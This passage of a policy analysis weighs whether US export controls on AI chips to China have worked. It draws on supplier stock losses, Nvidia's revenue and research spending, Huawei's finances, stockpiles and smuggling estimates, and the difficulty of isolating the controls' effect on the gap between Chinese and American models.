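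abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 per cent more than predicted in the weeks after an announcement, and the losses added up to $130 billion. The affected companies then had lower profits, employment and bank lending than comparable firms. They also dropped some Chinese customers that were not under controls, and there was no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

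These controls apply to particular customers, so the result does not carry over directly to the AI chip rules. China's share of Nvidia's revenue, by contrast, halved from 26 per cent to 13 per cent between the 2022 and 2025 financial years. Had the share stayed at 26 per cent, Nvidia's revenue from China would have been about $17 billion higher in the 2025 financial year. That figure probably overstates the loss, because American demand for AI chips grew so fast that China's share would most likely have fallen anyway.

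CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a commentary by a trade lawyer, argues that the controls cut the revenue American chipmakers need for research and divert their effort to weaker products. Yet Nvidia's research budget rose from $5.3 billion to $12.9 billion over the same three years, so any damage to its research has been small compared with the growth in AI. The argument could become stronger if that growth slows.

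The controls seriously damaged Huawei's phone business, but they did not reduce its research, and they gave it an urgent reason to work on chips. After Huawei lost access to TSMC, its revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021. It kept research spending at about 143 billion yuan that year and raised it to 180 billion by 2024.

One company's experience does not establish how the controls affected the whole industry, and broader comparisons are difficult. Comparing the patents of firms on the Entity List with those of similar unlisted firms can mislead, because BIS tends to list technologically important companies, which would probably have patented more than others anyway. Beijing may also give listed firms extra subsidies, in which case the comparison measures the combined effect of the American restriction and the Chinese response. Unlisted firms may start replacing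 American parts too, because they fear being listed next. A patent for a chip design is also not evidence that anyone can manufacture the chip in volume.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The American rules have changed so often that there is no single "controlled" period to study. The best Nvidia data centre chip that a Chinese company could legally import became faster, then slower, then faster again:

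| Period | Best permitted chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Until August 2022 | A100 | 312 |
| November 2022 to October 2023 | A800, then H800 | 312, then 990 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 148 |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | 148 |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 990 |

Chinese companies could buy the H800 for much of 2023, and the controls on arithmetic speed became severe only at the end of that year. A study that dated the controls from October 2022 would still count 2023 as a year of restriction.

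Stockpiles delayed the effect further. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that China's largest internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips ahead of tighter rules. Tencent said in May 2025 that it had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. These chips can work for years, so models from 2025 and 2026 partly reflect what companies could buy in 2023.

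Smuggling and rented compute make China's total computing power harder to estimate. The estimate of smuggled compute behind the one-third figure ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If legal and domestic supply stayed the same, China's total would be about 1.6 million at the low end of that range and 2.9 million at the high end. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and may have used to train some of the models by which evaluators judge the controls.

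Researchers also cannot observe how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without controls, and the uncontrolled industries that Feith cites, such as solar panels, are too different from chipmaking to serve as a comparison. Comparing China before and after 2022 does not work well either, because demand for AI chips grew enormously at almost the same time, after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The case for success and the case for failure

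Feith argues that the controls have worked best where China depends on something it cannot replace. He sees several signs of "a policy that is biting". Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have not made leading chips in large numbers. Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, and Chinese developers complain of shortages. Brokers take legal risks to smuggle in chips that would be easy to buy in a free market.

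They are good evidence that the policy has hurt China, but weaker evidence that it has achieved its aim, because Chinese models have stayed about seven or eight months behind American ones. Supporters can answer that the lag would have closed without the controls, or that it will grow as stockpiles age and American production accelerates. Both are plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, and the second is a forecast. Supporters also have to account for the lead that American chip companies already had in 2022, and for Beijing's decision to turn away chips it could have had.

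People who think the controls failed mainly point to the competitive models that Chinese companies built anyway. China now has the world's fastest supercomputer, and its chipmakers have customers who would once have bought from Nvidia. The CSIS commentary predicts that China will remove American technology from its products altogether, which would put those products beyond the reach of future controls.

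The behaviour of Chinese buyers is hard to reconcile with that view. If domestic chips were good enough, companies would not have bought so many licensed Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek would not have returned to Nvidia for training. Another difficulty is that Huawei's newest chip has a lower TPP than its previous one, six years after the United States cut the company off from TSMC. Chinese substitution may still succeed, but so far it has been much more convincing in a single state supercomputer than in the mass production of AI chips.

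The evidence that the controls reduced China's supply of AI chips is much stronger than the evidence that they widened the gap between Chinese and American models. Supporters and critics often fail to address each other's arguments because they rely on different measures. A laboratory can have far too few chips for its plans and still release a model that is only months behind, especially if it can learn from published research and from the answers of competitors' models. The shortage may have more effect on how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve, which the usual tests of a model's ability do not measure.
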